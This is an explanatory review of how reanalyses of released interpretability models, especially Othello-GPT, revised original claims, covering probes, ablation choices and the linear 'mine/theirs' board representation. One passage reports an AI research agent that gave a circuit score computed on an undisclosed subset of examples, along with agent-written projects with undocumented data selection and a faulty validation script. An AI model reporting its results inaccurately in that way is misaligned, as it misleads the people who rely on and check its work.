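# Reanalyses of released interpretability models and data that revised the original claims

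## Released models, code and data, and what a reanalysis can change

Some interpretability researchers publish the model, code or data behind a result, and others have used that material to recheck it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found the state of the board in the network's activations, but linear classifiers recovered it poorly, and they took this as a sign that the network does not store the board in a linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear classifiers on the published network's activations to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. These classifiers recovered the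 board almost perfectly.

A reanalysis is a new study that uses the original model, code or data. The released material is whatever the original authors made public. Reanalyses have examined, among other work, OpenAI's automated explanations of GPT-2 neurons and the circuit reported for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, or similar networks small enough to analyze in detail.

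### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In Othello-GPT, it is a move, such as A4, and there are 60 possible tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and its vectors each contain 512 numbers. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way for a given input. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

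Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector; it adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before the layer, $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has added its output, and the notation leaves out a rescaling step. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much any one component put into it.

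Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a made-up example to show what the parts of a layer do. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". At the position of "Peace", the residual stream starts as the vector for that word alone. An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the same position. A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit for "Prize".

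An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds to the stream a mixture of information drawn mostly from the positions with high weights. Researchers number heads by layer and place, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Neurons are in the other part of the layer, the feed-forward network or MLP, which works on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream. Real neurons are seldom as simple as the one for "Prize". As Barez and colleagues note, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, which makes it hard to describe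 accurately in one line.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For Othello-GPT, the property is the state of one square, which has three possible values, and the input is the residual-stream vector $x$ after some layer. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where the learned weight matrix $W$ produces three scores, each a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues adds a hidden layer and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The moves determine the true board, so the probe's accuracy is easy to measure on positions held out from its training.

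High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but the probe may have computed the property itself. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case, in which a powerful enough model used as the probe could extract the list of past moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch. Researchers guard against this by training the same probe on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did, or on random labels, and comparing the scores. They also prefer linear probes where they can, since a weighted sum can do little computation.

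High probe accuracy also does not show that the network uses the information, which may be left over from an earlier step and not used by any later layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a version of Othello-GPT with one layer and one head that picks a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovers the board from this network about as well as from the first layer of larger versions, but the network's choice of move does not causally depend on that information. In a four-layer version it does, so the probe score alone would not have distinguished the two networks.

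### Interventions and ablation

Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses some piece of information. They change an activation while the network runs, let the remaining layers compute from the new value, and observe the output. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on a board with that disc flipped.

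Activation patching, a common form of intervention, replaces an activation with one from a second input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run, and checks whether the output shifts towards "Paris". If it does, that activation carries information about the landmark. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the second prompt were the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would find activations that carry information about the prompt's language but miss those that carry information about the landmark, because both prompts name the same landmark.

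An ablation removes the information a model component carries. For example, GPT-2 small tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and some attention head might carry that name to the end of the sentence. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many sentences that have the same pattern but other names. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other sentence, such as the same one with Alice and Bob, and usually repeats this over many draws.

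These substitutions can give different results. An activation of zero has no special meaning in the network and can push later layers outside their normal range of inputs, so a drop in performance may come from the disruption itself. Mean and resample ablation are less disruptive. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete what varies across the chosen sentences and keep what is constant. In the example, they would remove the name but could keep the information that a name should come next. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements. These quantities differ because the network has many nonlinear steps.

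Such choices matter a good deal for claims about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it, so the score depends on what they put in place of the ablated parts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that the metric and the set of reference inputs can alter an ablation result, and that papers often leave all three choices implicit.

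An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead. If either of two heads is enough for the task, ablating one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Conversely, a patch can change the output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that an effect on the output identifies a mechanism only under further assumptions, such as that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway. They audited ten hand-picked interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions, though this sample can't show how common the omission is. Their logical point doesn't depend on the count, and an outsider who has the model can test some of the assumptions directly.

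### What outsiders can do with a release

The weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the most useful material to have. With them, outsiders can run the model on any input, record its activations and intervene on them. They can also relabel, which means keeping the network and training a new probe for a different property, as Nanda and colleagues did to reach their result. And they can test a claim on new inputs. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 small in 2019, so anyone can give that model sentences that the discoverers of a circuit never tried.

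Code lets an outsider rerun the original experiment. Training code also lets them train a new network from a different random starting point and check whether the same structure forms. Analysis code records decisions that a paper may not mention, such as which examples went into an average. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured what running the code adds to reading the paper. They built an AI agent to evaluate interpretability research and compared its verdicts with those of human experts who used the same checklists. Agreement was above 80% when the agent could run the code and about 45% on average when it could only read. The problems that came to light included undocumented data selection criteria and a validation script that checked whether an item was on a list instead of whether the task was valid. Of the 30 projects evaluated, 20 were by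 AI research agents and ten by humans, so the failure rates are weak evidence about published papers.

Prompts and labelled datasets are useful even without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked four published probing studies by measuring how well the input text alone predicts the property each probe was meant to detect. That calculation needs the original inputs, labels, and train-test split, but no activations.

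Datasets of explanations are a less common kind of release. OpenAI's dataset contains short written descriptions of what individual GPT-2 neurons respond to. Outsiders can re-evaluate these descriptions without changing them, by scoring them with a different test from OpenAI's or checking them against the neurons' behaviour on new text.

When a release is partial, outside researchers have to guess the missing details. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to replicate, on open models, an earlier finding about how a language model plans the rhymes in a poem. The original study did not report intervention strengths or baseline probabilities, and its figures were interactive graphics without printed numbers. The replication had to reconstruct those values before comparing results.

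### Numbers, conclusions and outcomes

A recheck can fail to reproduce a reported number. Bai and colleagues describe an AI research agent that searched for the circuit behind a task with acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as the circuit's score. Rerunning the work gave 0.72 in all three evaluation runs, although the circuits overlapped. The agent had computed its correlation on only a subset of the examples. The higher score is better for the circuit, but a reader of the report could not have known what the 0.66 measured.

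In other cases, a reanalysis reproduces the original number but does not support the original conclusion. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as obtaining consistent results from new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) uses a third term, robustness, to mean that other reasonable analyses of the same data give similar findings. Much reanalysis in interpretability tests robustness in this sense, using the same network with a different label, metric or ablation. Running the network on new prompts is closer to replication.

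A reanalysis can change a paper's numerical results without changing its conclusion, or the reverse. In the robustness study that the Center for Open Science describes, at least five analysts reworked the data behind each of 100 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, but 74% reached the same conclusion. With Othello-GPT, the result held but the conclusion changed. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes on black and white labels, and these did poorly, much as Li and colleagues had reported, but they drew a different inference from the poor score. In a related case, *Planning or Improvisation?* reproduced the shape of the original curve on open models, but its probes did not find the internal features that were supposed to explain the curve.

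A reanalysis can overturn, narrow or sharpen a claim. It overturns a claim by showing that it is false. It narrows a claim by showing that it holds only for fewer inputs or models, or only in a weaker wording. It sharpens a claim by confirming it and making it more exact. One paper usually makes several claims, and a reanalysis may affect each differently. Li and colleagues claimed that Othello-GPT tracks the board and that it does so in a nonlinear form. A reanalysis overturned the claim about form. It sharpened the claim about tracking by showing that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

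Whether a reanalysis narrows or overturns a claim depends partly on how broadly one reads the claim. Garg found that some of the four probing claims hold up and that the text itself largely accounts for others. Where the text predicts a property nearly as well as the activations do, "the model represents this property" reduces to something like "the activations preserve information already in the text". Readers would call the original claim narrowed if they took it to mean only that the property can be decoded, and overturned if they took it to mean that the model had worked the property out for itself.

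## Othello-GPT: from a nonlinear to a linear record of the board

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game begins with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the enclosed discs. A move that would flip nothing is illegal, and a player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

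A list of moves in Othello shows which squares have discs on them, but working out the colours takes a good deal of computation, because one move can flip discs several squares away and a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues chose the game because its rules are simpler than those of chess, yet it has far too many possible games for a network to memorize.

### The original experiment

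Li and colleagues trained their main network on the move sequences of 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorization, they trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games outside its training data.

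Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each of the 8 layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The linear probes were wrong between 20.4% and 23.1% of the time, depending on the layer. On a network with random weights they were wrong 27% to 29% of the time, so training the network improved their accuracy only slightly. The nonlinear probes' error rate was 11.3% after the first layer and fell to 1.7% after the seventh, while on the random network it stayed near 26%. When they repeated the probe training with 100 random seeds, the error rates varied by about a tenth of a percentage point or less, so random variation in probe training doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of probe.

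They concluded from the linear result that if the network has an internal representation of the board, "it does not have a simple linear form". They put this more strongly in the paper's conclusion, writing that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The probes showed that no weighted sum of the activations reliably gives black, white or empty. Drawing a conclusion from this about the form of the network's own record requires assuming that the network sorts discs into black and white.

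The edits came next. To flip a disc in the network's record, Li and colleagues ran gradient descent through the nonlinear probe. They held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation vector $x$ until the probe's answer matched an altered board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far the prediction is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They made the edit at the latest move, starting at one layer and repeating it at every later layer. An edit at a single layer tended not to last, because later layers restored information about the original board.

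To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Over a second set of 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second set is the harder test because its positions cannot have appeared in the network's training games.

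Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares matter for a given move, changing one square at a time and recording how far the move's probability fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that make the move legal. This is good evidence that the network uses the information the nonlinear probe reads. It does not show what form that information takes, because an edit made through a nonlinear probe can succeed even if the underlying record is linear.

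### How Nanda used the release

Li and colleagues published the weights, the games, and the code for training the network, training the probes and making the edits. According to a February 2023 note in the code repository, *Othello World*, Nanda had released a version of the model for TransformerLens, his software library for recording and changing a transformer's activations.

Nanda had found the paper convincing but suspected that its methods were more powerful than necessary. He expected networks to store each feature as a direction in activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. Attention heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums, so they can use such a feature directly. He saw two possible explanations for the linear probes' failure: either the network stored the board in a form that no weighted sum can read, or it stored some simpler features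 linearly and the nonlinear probe combined them into colours. He leaned towards the second but took the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

Nanda later learned that two researchers had disagreed about this before the answer was known. By his account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation really was nonlinear. Because the result could have contradicted Olah's prediction, it is better evidence for the linear hypothesis than an explanation constructed afterwards.

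Before training any probes, Nanda took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, from H0 to G0 in his numbering of the squares. This made C0, previously a legal next move, illegal. He then patched activations from the original run into the altered one, one component at a time, and measured the score for C0. Most components made little difference, but neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the lost score.

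He ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where this neuron was most active. In some of them, D1 held a black disc and E2 a white one, and in others the colours were reversed. When he relabelled the discs according to whose turn it was, D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held a disc of the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so a disc placed on C0 by that player would enclose the one on D1. The neuron seemed to detect this particular way for C0 to be a legal move. This description was incomplete, since the neuron also slightly raised the score for D1, which is never a legal move when a disc is already there.

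A few other neurons showed the same alternation. Nanda wrote in his notes that perhaps the "internal repns don't actually care about white or black", and that training one probe across all turns might have made the probe fail. He had never trained a probe before, and he tried the version that was easiest to code, with one linear probe trained on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both used the ordinary black, white and empty labels.

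Each probe was almost perfectly accurate. When he swapped the two colours of the Black-to-move probe and used it on White's turns, it still worked fairly well, though less so in the corners of the board. The two probes had learned directions that were nearly the negatives of each other. He then edited the residual stream after layer 4 by reversing the sign of its component along the direction for one square, which needed no gradient descent. The network's predictions moved towards the legal moves of the altered board.

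Nanda got these results in about 20 hours. He scored the probes on 100 games and left out the first and last five moves of each, which he believed made the task somewhat easier than the original. He tried the edits on a handful of examples and had to adjust their strength and, in one case, move the edit to layer 3. He called the edits the weakest part of the work. The probe result was much harder to doubt, because accuracy went from poor to nearly perfect when he changed only which positions he gave the probe.

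### Why no weighted sum gives the colour

To see why, let $m=+1$ if a given disc belongs to the player about to move (mine) and $m=-1$ if it belongs to the opponent (theirs). Let $p=+1$ if Black is about to move and $p=-1$ if White is. If black counts as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the disc's colour is $m \times p$.

| Disc | To move | $m$ | $p$ | Colour $mp$ | $\lvert m+p\rvert-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
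| mine | Black | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ (black) | $+1$ |
| mine | White | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ (white) | $-1$ |
| theirs | Black | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ (white) | $-1$ |
| theirs | White | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ (black) | $+1$ |

Suppose that the network stores $m$ and $p$ linearly, each along its own direction. A linear probe can then compute any sum of the form $am+bp+d$, and it needs a positive result for black discs and a negative one for white discs. The two black rows require

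$$a+b+d>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+d>0.$$

Adding these gives $2d>0$, so $d$ must be positive. The two white rows require

$$a-b+d<0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+d<0,$$

and adding these gives $2d<0$, so $d$ must be negative. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $d$ satisfies all four conditions. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot compute.

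A small nonlinear probe has no such difficulty. The last column of the table gives the right colour in every row, and two ReLU units are enough to compute it, because $|u|=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$:

$$mp=|m+p|-1=\mathrm{ReLU}(m+p)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-m-p)-1.$$

With a white disc and White to move, for example, $m+p=0$, both units output zero, and the result is $-1$, which is white. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues have a hidden layer of such units, and Nanda guessed that the probes had learned to combine the two features in this way. He had considered taking apart one of the released probes at the start of the project but decided it would be too much trouble, so he did not test the guess.

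Training a linear probe only on alternate moves avoids this problem. On Black's turns $p$ is always $+1$, so the colour is $m$ and the probe needs a weight of $+1$ on $m$. On White's turns the colour is $-m$, so the weight must be $-1$. This is why his two probes pointed in nearly opposite directions, and why one of them worked on the other player's turns once he had swapped its colours. A single probe trained on every turn has to use the same weight throughout, although half the data needs $+1$ and the other half needs $-1$.

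Relabelling the colours as "mine" and "theirs" solves the problem for all turns at once. This multiplies each colour by $p$. Since $p^2=1$, the new target is $mp\times p=m$, which a linear probe can read directly. The researcher does the multiplication while preparing the labels, so the probe doesn't have to.

The example also roughly predicts a linear probe's accuracy on black and white labels. If the four rows of the table are equally common, neither $m$ nor $p$ correlates with colour, and a linear probe trained in the usual way does best by giving black and white equal probability. It can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, because a square is empty until someone plays on it. Over the first 59 moves of a full game, an average of 30 of the 64 squares, or about 47%, are empty. A probe that recognized all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right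 on that 47% plus half of the remaining 53%, or about 73% in total. This is close to the 75% that later researchers measured.

The random-network control could not have caught the problem. It correctly shows that the nonlinear probe cannot work out the board from traces of the moves alone, but a random network does not compute $m$, so the probe has nothing to multiply by $p$. The trained network has already done almost all of the computation, and multiplying $m$ by $p$ is enough to turn a nearly useless score into an excellent one.

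### The follow-up paper

Nanda and colleagues, including Wattenberg, strengthened the evidence for the finding. Andrew Lee, who ran all of the paper's experiments, used the released weights, trained a separate probe for each layer on all turns, and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly, with $x^0$ to $x^7$ marking successive points in the residual stream.

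| Point in the stream | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

A probe with 75% accuracy gets about 16 of the 64 squares wrong per board on average, while one with 99.5% accuracy gets about one square wrong in every three boards. The linear probe with relative labels also does better than the nonlinear probe with absolute labels.

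The table's column for relative labels most likely starts one layer later than the other two. In the paper's notation, $x^0$ is the stream before the first layer, which contains only the latest move and its place in the game, and no probe could read 90.9% of the board from that. Moving the column down by a row would not affect the comparison, because the linear score on absolute labels stays close to 75% from $x^1$ onwards.

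Nanda and colleagues then repeated the test of edits on 1,000 cases. In place of gradient descent, they added a fixed vector to the stream at each layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha w$$

where $w$ is the linear probe's direction for the wanted state of one square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When the aim was to flip a disc, the network made an average of 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 with the original gradient method, and 0.10 with the added vector. They also tried erasing a disc, which the original study had not done. The errors there were 2.73 with no edit, 0.11 with the gradient method and 0.02 with the added vector. The flipping scores are too close to show that either method is better, and Nanda and colleagues described the two as equally effective. A single direction per square was enough to do what had previously taken several steps of optimization through a nonlinear probe. They did have to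 add the vector at a sufficient number of layers, much as the original edits had to continue through the later ones.

The edits show that the network uses the record the linear probe found, but not that it relies on this record alone. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable.

The two papers differ on one number, the accuracy of linear probes on black and white labels. Li and colleagues' best result was 79.6% (reported as an error of 20.4%), whereas the best in the follow-up is 75.0%. Neither paper explains the difference. Other measurements are closer to the follow-up's result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports 74.9% to 75.8% across the layers of a newly trained 8-layer network, and Garg measured 74.5% on the released network. The discrepancy has little effect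 on the argument, since both results are far below the accuracy obtained with relative labels.

Other experiments have also reproduced the high score. The newly trained network reached 99.5% with relative labels, so the result does not depend on one set of released weights. Garg measured 98.6% on the original network with fewer training positions, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% at layer 5 of the same network on 1,000 held-out games.

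### Overturned or sharpened

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results "do not contradict" those of the first paper but add to the understanding of world models. The measurements do agree, since the new paper reproduced both the gap between the two kinds of probe and the success of the gradient edits. Nanda also argued in his post that his work strengthened the first paper's main result, because a record that simple tools can read and change is less likely to be an artefact of the tools.

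Li and colleagues were wrong to conclude that any internal representation of the board lacks a simple linear form. A board labelled "mine" and "theirs" is such a representation, because the labels fix the colour of every disc once one knows whose turn it is, and it has a simple linear form. The claim would have been true if it had covered only black and white labels, for the reason shown in the worked example, but it covered any representation of the board in the network.

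One could argue that the difference is only a matter of description. Nanda and colleagues discuss an example that Wattenberg contributed, in which a network computes gravitational force and researchers find a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The researchers could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

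Relabelling may also make linearity too easy to find. A researcher with enough freedom in choosing the labels could make any set of activations look linear, for instance by defining the property as the output of some weighted sum. If the labels here had been chosen that way, the 99% accuracy would be very little evidence that the model records the board linearly.

There were good reasons for this choice. The relabelling applies one rule to all 64 squares. It also fits the task, because changing the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. A network that predicts moves for both players can therefore use one set of rules for "mine" and "theirs" instead of two. There was also evidence from outside the probe. The neuron on the C0 diagonal responded to whose disc it was before anyone had trained a probe on that basis, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that look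 only at the current player's past moves or only at the opponent's. Similar reasoning applies to the gravity example. If the rest of the network uses the squared distance, that is a reason to describe the neuron in those terms, and it does not depend on the observer.

The follow-up paper warns against "projecting our preconceptions". The original experiment was careful and had proper controls, but it gave a misleading answer because it used black and white, which seemed the obvious categories for an Othello board. Releasing the network did more to fix this than further controls on the same labels could have, because it let Nanda look at what individual neurons responded to and find better categories. He could not have done this from the published error rates.

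Li and colleagues revised the original paper in June 2024, more than a year after Nanda's post. The abstract still reports "an emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state", and the conclusion still has the phrase about being nonlinear in an essential way. The revised text neither mentions nor cites the linear finding, so someone who reads only this paper will not learn that its conclusion has been corrected. The omission does not seem to reflect a dispute, since Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, gave Nanda comments on his post, and Wattenberg is an author of both the original paper and the later one that helped correct it.

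Later work on Othello-GPT starts from the corrected, linear account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a study of the rules that individual neurons follow, attributes the nonlinear reading to the initial investigations and treats the linear representation of the board as established. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) defines the board's labels as current player, opponent and empty from the outset, and investigates what further structure the linear directions share. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier studies of chess-playing language models also found that linear probes succeeded when pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" but failed when they were labelled white and black.

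## Othello-GPT: how the board is computed and how moves are chosen

Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, and edits to that representation change its predicted moves. These results don't show how the network works out the board from a list of moves, or whether it needs the whole board for every prediction. It can't simply keep a board and flip the enclosed discs after each move, as the rules of Othello would suggest, because it has only 8 layers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, applying up to 60 updates one after another would take about 60 layers.

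### Legal moves before the full board

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the released network computes the board before it chooses moves. They applied the board probe at every layer and recorded the first layer at which it classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final conversion to move scores at every layer and recorded the first layer at which the top-ranked moves were all legal. If the network derives its moves from the computed board, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves.

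From about move 30, the model sometimes computed the moves before the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. Because requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, Nanda and colleagues also tried requiring only 90% of them, or only the squares that make each legal move playable. The late-game pattern remained in both tests.

Late in the game, Othello-GPT could plausibly use a shortcut to find legal moves, because few squares are empty and each of them is increasingly likely to be legal. The network identifies the empty squares in its first layer, where attention heads copy the list of past moves to the current position. Immediately after this step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines emptiness with some simple local feature, such as whether the player's own discs surround the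 square, but they did not identify the mechanism.

Board edits still work at this stage. Across 1,000 positions after move 30, adding the probe's direction for a changed square left an average of 0.112 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues think this hints that the network may have several circuits for the same job, or may make a rough prediction early and correct it later from the board. The result can't distinguish between these explanations, because they added the direction throughout the layers, so an early shortcut could have used it too.

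The record of the board also becomes less accurate towards the end of the game. A perfect board may be unnecessary by then, or the network may fail to compute one and use something else instead. Its predictions also get slightly worse. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability on illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, rises to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate reported by Li and colleagues, which is based only on the network's top choice and covers the whole game.

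### Many local rules

In July 2024, four researchers in a training programme run by Nanda published an interim account of how the same network computes the board. They proposed that the network adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board and each right most of the time, rather than using a single compact algorithm.

One of their rules involves neuron 421 in layer 1. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable heuristic because A4 is on the edge of the board, and a disc placed there often captures a line of discs running inwards. Neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 switch neuron 377 off if B4 appears earlier in the list of moves.

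The rule does not depend on whether A4 captured anything along that line. Suppose B4 and C4 hold the current player's discs and D4 is empty. The opponent's disc on A4 captures nothing in that direction, so the move must have been legal because of another line. B4 and C4 should stay "mine", but the neuron still pushes them towards "theirs". In such cases the network takes more layers to reach the right answer, as other components outweigh the mistake. The researchers saw similar reversals across many games, where the probe's reading of a square rose and fell through the first five layers. They also found that the rule does not apply to the same shape elsewhere on the board, as a general flipping procedure would.

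For the second step, from board to moves, they looked at patterns. A pattern is an empty square plus a line of discs that makes a move there legal, and the board has 1,036 of them. The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is on above some threshold, and asked whether it was on exactly when at least one of a group of patterns was present. They scored this with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often a pattern is there when the neuron is on) and recall $R$ (how often the neuron is on when a pattern is there):

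$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. The neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including more neurons raised the coverage to 90.6%.

A neuron can match a pattern without affecting the output, so the researchers ablated these neurons and measured the change in the predicted moves. Layers 0 to 2 had few of them. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the others (0.03%). In layer 7, it raised the matching move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The researchers guess that these neurons even out the scores, since moves in the training games were drawn uniformly from the legal ones and the best prediction gives each legal move the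 same probability.

The account of how the model chooses moves is better supported than the account of how it computes the board. Hundreds of neurons closely match move patterns, but the detailed evidence that the model uses local rules to compute the disc colours consists of one worked-out example and the wavering of the probe. The four researchers said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm running alongside the rules.

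### A failed test and an objection

The network tracks which discs each move flips, which is the hard part of computing the board. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the discs flipped by the latest move, and it reached an F1 score of 97% in the middle layers. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the predictions moved towards the legal moves of a board on which that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors was 0.486, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

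A bachelor's thesis, written up in 2025, tested whether rule-following neurons do this flipping. The student defined a rule by the disc at the far end of a captured line, the direction of the line, and the number of discs to flip, then listed the neurons that were more active when each rule applied. If these neurons flip the discs, the right discs should still flip when all the other neurons in a layer are ablated. In most layers, ablating the others gave no better results than ablating every neuron. Results improved only in later layers, where so many neurons counted as rule-following that few were left to ablate.

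The student called this mild evidence against the local-rules account. His threshold for assigning neurons to rules was loose, he tried only one family of rules, and he thought a bug was possible. The procedure worked on the one example he had examined closely, so some neurons probably do behave as the account describes. It failed when he scaled up from a few convincing cases, and the 2024 account of the colours also relies on very few cases.

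He had more success with attention. Many heads attend only to moves by one of the two players, and he proposed that they copy each disc's colour forward from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. Across 64,000 games, this description matched the attention layers' effect on disc colours 82% of the time, and up to 97% for some layers, stages of the game and parts of the board. Copying colours forward is more general than a rule about A4, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* classes it among the mechanisms that are not rule-based.

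Other readers of the 2024 results questioned the contrast between local rules and a proper algorithm. If the network finishes its board for move 20 in layer 5, the computation for move 21 can read that board only from layer 6 onwards, when its own board should already be done. A component that calculated flips from the previous board would need its own earlier output as input, and a transformer cannot loop in this way. It has to work from unfinished boards, so using rules that are usually right and correcting their errors later may be close to the best design available at this depth.

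The same applies to checking for legal moves. A programmer would write a short loop over the squares, which a computer would run as a long series of local checks. A network that does all the checks at once needs separate machinery for each square, and someone looking only at that machinery would see many rules that seem unrelated. On this view, the rules are an algorithm written out in full if a short description could generate all of them. The A4 rule's failure to carry over to other squares is evidence against such a description, but one rule is a small sample.

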